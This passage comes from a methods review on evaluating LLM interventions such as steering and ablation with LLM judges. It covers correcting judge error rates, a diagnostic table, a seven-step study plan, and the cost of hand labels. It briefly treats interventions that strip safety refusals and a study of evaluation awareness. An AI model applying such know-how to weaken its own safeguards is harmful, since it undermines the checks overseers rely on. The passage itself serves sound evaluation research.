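In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, and estimate s and f from replies that people have labelled. If a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 reports a rate of 30% over a very large number of replies, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

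This correction, unlike one based on precision, still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, but it fails if s or f changes. In the refusal example, applying the old sensitivity of 0.95 to the second condition gives an estimated true rate of 45%, which seems to confirm the false effect, while the correct sensitivity of 0.50 gives 90%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (s − f = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), so the shared correction magnified the error.

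No formula can fully correct the verdicts of a judge that can barely tell right from wrong. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A different method started from each model's human-labelled accuracy and used the judge only to refine it. It correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

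### From a pattern to the next test

The way in which two measures disagree often suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Logits move, text does not | The change is too small to alter the most likely reply, or affects only the first token or the answer letters | Sample many replies per prompt; reassign the letters |
| Text changes, forced choice does not | The fixed options don't cover what the model now writes | Remove the options and label the written answers |
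| Refusal phrases vanish, harm does not rise | Soft refusals, useless answers or broken text | Label each reply for refusal, harm and coherence |
| One reply looks safe, the worst of many does not | Rare harmful replies, or a judge's false alarms adding up | Read the flagged replies; give the unmodified model as many tries |
| Judges report different rates but the same order | Different thresholds | Hand-label some replies if the rate itself matters |
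| Judges reverse the order | Different definitions, or error rates that vary between systems | Hand-label replies from every system |
| A judge reports no fall from a rate near zero | There was no room to fall | Use prompts on which the behaviour is common |
| Behaviour changes, a probe's reading does not | The probe detects the content of the prompt, or information the behaviour no longer depends on | Test whether the probe predicts behaviour among similar prompts |
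| A random control also changes the result | General disruption | Try more random directions; check coherence |

Disagreement between judges doesn't always change a study's conclusion. In *MetaSteer* (2026), three judges from different companies gave somewhat different scores but ranked the steering methods in the same order, so the choice of judge didn't affect which method came out best. Agreement can also be uninformative when scores have little room to change. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), average judge scores were close to zero before any steering, so steering could hardly have lowered them, whatever its effect on the model.

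### A study plan

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations before a study begins. The order of the steps matters because later choices depend on the claim.

1. State the claim, including the behaviour, the requests and the number of attempts. "Ablation removes safety" is too vague to test. "With one reply per request, the ablated model gives more harmful answers to these 200 requests" is specific enough. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set and found that complying would clearly break the relevant policy in only one case.

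2. Choose the measure that matches the claim. Gao and colleagues accept answer scores as evidence that steering moves answer scores, but they ask for written answers, evaluated separately, to support a claim about what a model generates. A claim that unlearning has removed knowledge needs a test of the activations or of relearning.

3. Add a measure of another kind, preferably one that fails for different reasons. A second judge may share the first one's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. For refusal, a phrase list and a harm judge make a useful pair.

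4. Include a matched random control, with the same size, layer and strength as the real intervention. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in generated stories, a random direction alone lowered the target rate by 6.6 points. Compared with that control, steering up added 23.7 points and steering down removed 17.8. Compared with no steering, the figures would be about 17 and 24, which reverses the order of the two effects. One random direction is only a start. In SafeEvo, a single random set led to different conclusions under two measures. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) added a direction built from the same examples with shuffled labels, but limited its claim to the particular control directions it had tested.

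5. Label a sample by hand in every condition, without showing the labellers which condition a reply came from. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged replies. The true rate is then the flagged share times the proportion of flagged replies that are real cases, plus the unflagged share times the proportion of unflagged replies that are. This doesn't require the error rates to stay the same between conditions. In the refusal example, about 83% of the unflagged replies after the intervention would be refusals, so a sample of 50 would contain around 41 and expose the problem immediately.

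6. Fix the thresholds before seeing the test results. These include the steering strength, the cut-off for a judge's score and the treatment of partial refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, and both of the disagreements it reports between its judge and a person concerned the line between partial and full. If 20 of 100 replies are full refusals and 40 are partial, the refusal rate could be 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the rule.

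7. Report the result under each reasonable choice of judge, definition and threshold. In the ASSERT audit, changing the judge was enough to reverse the order of two systems. If a conclusion survives all the choices, the study can say so in a sentence and put the figures in an appendix. If it doesn't, readers need to know which choice it depends on. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of picking the most favourable estimate.

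### Cost and benefit

Not every experiment needs all seven steps. A researcher comparing 160 candidate directions can reasonably rank them by a first-token score and run the full set of checks only on the top-ranked one. The main risk is discarding a better candidate, which matters less than publishing a false conclusion about the one selected.

Hand labels are usually the most expensive part, but large effects need few of them. With 50 randomly chosen replies per condition, the 95% margin of error on each rate is at most about 14 points, which is enough to confirm a fall in refusals from 90% to 10%, even without a judge. But a study would need about 1,600 labels per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between rates near 50%.

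An accurate judge can reduce that number, but an inaccurate one can increase it. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to estimate the true rate directly with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that has labelled a very large set. If the judge is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, their formula implies that the corrected estimate can be more precise than the direct one only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise for true rates between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

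The other steps take less work. Stating the claim and fixing thresholds take some thought but no computation, and a phrase match on existing replies takes almost none. Random controls need no extra people, but using five random directions means generating and judging five more sets of replies. If a team has time for only one extra check on written replies, reading some of the unflagged ones in each condition is probably the best choice. It takes an hour or two and can reveal missed refusals, useless answers and broken text that don't show up in the headline rate.
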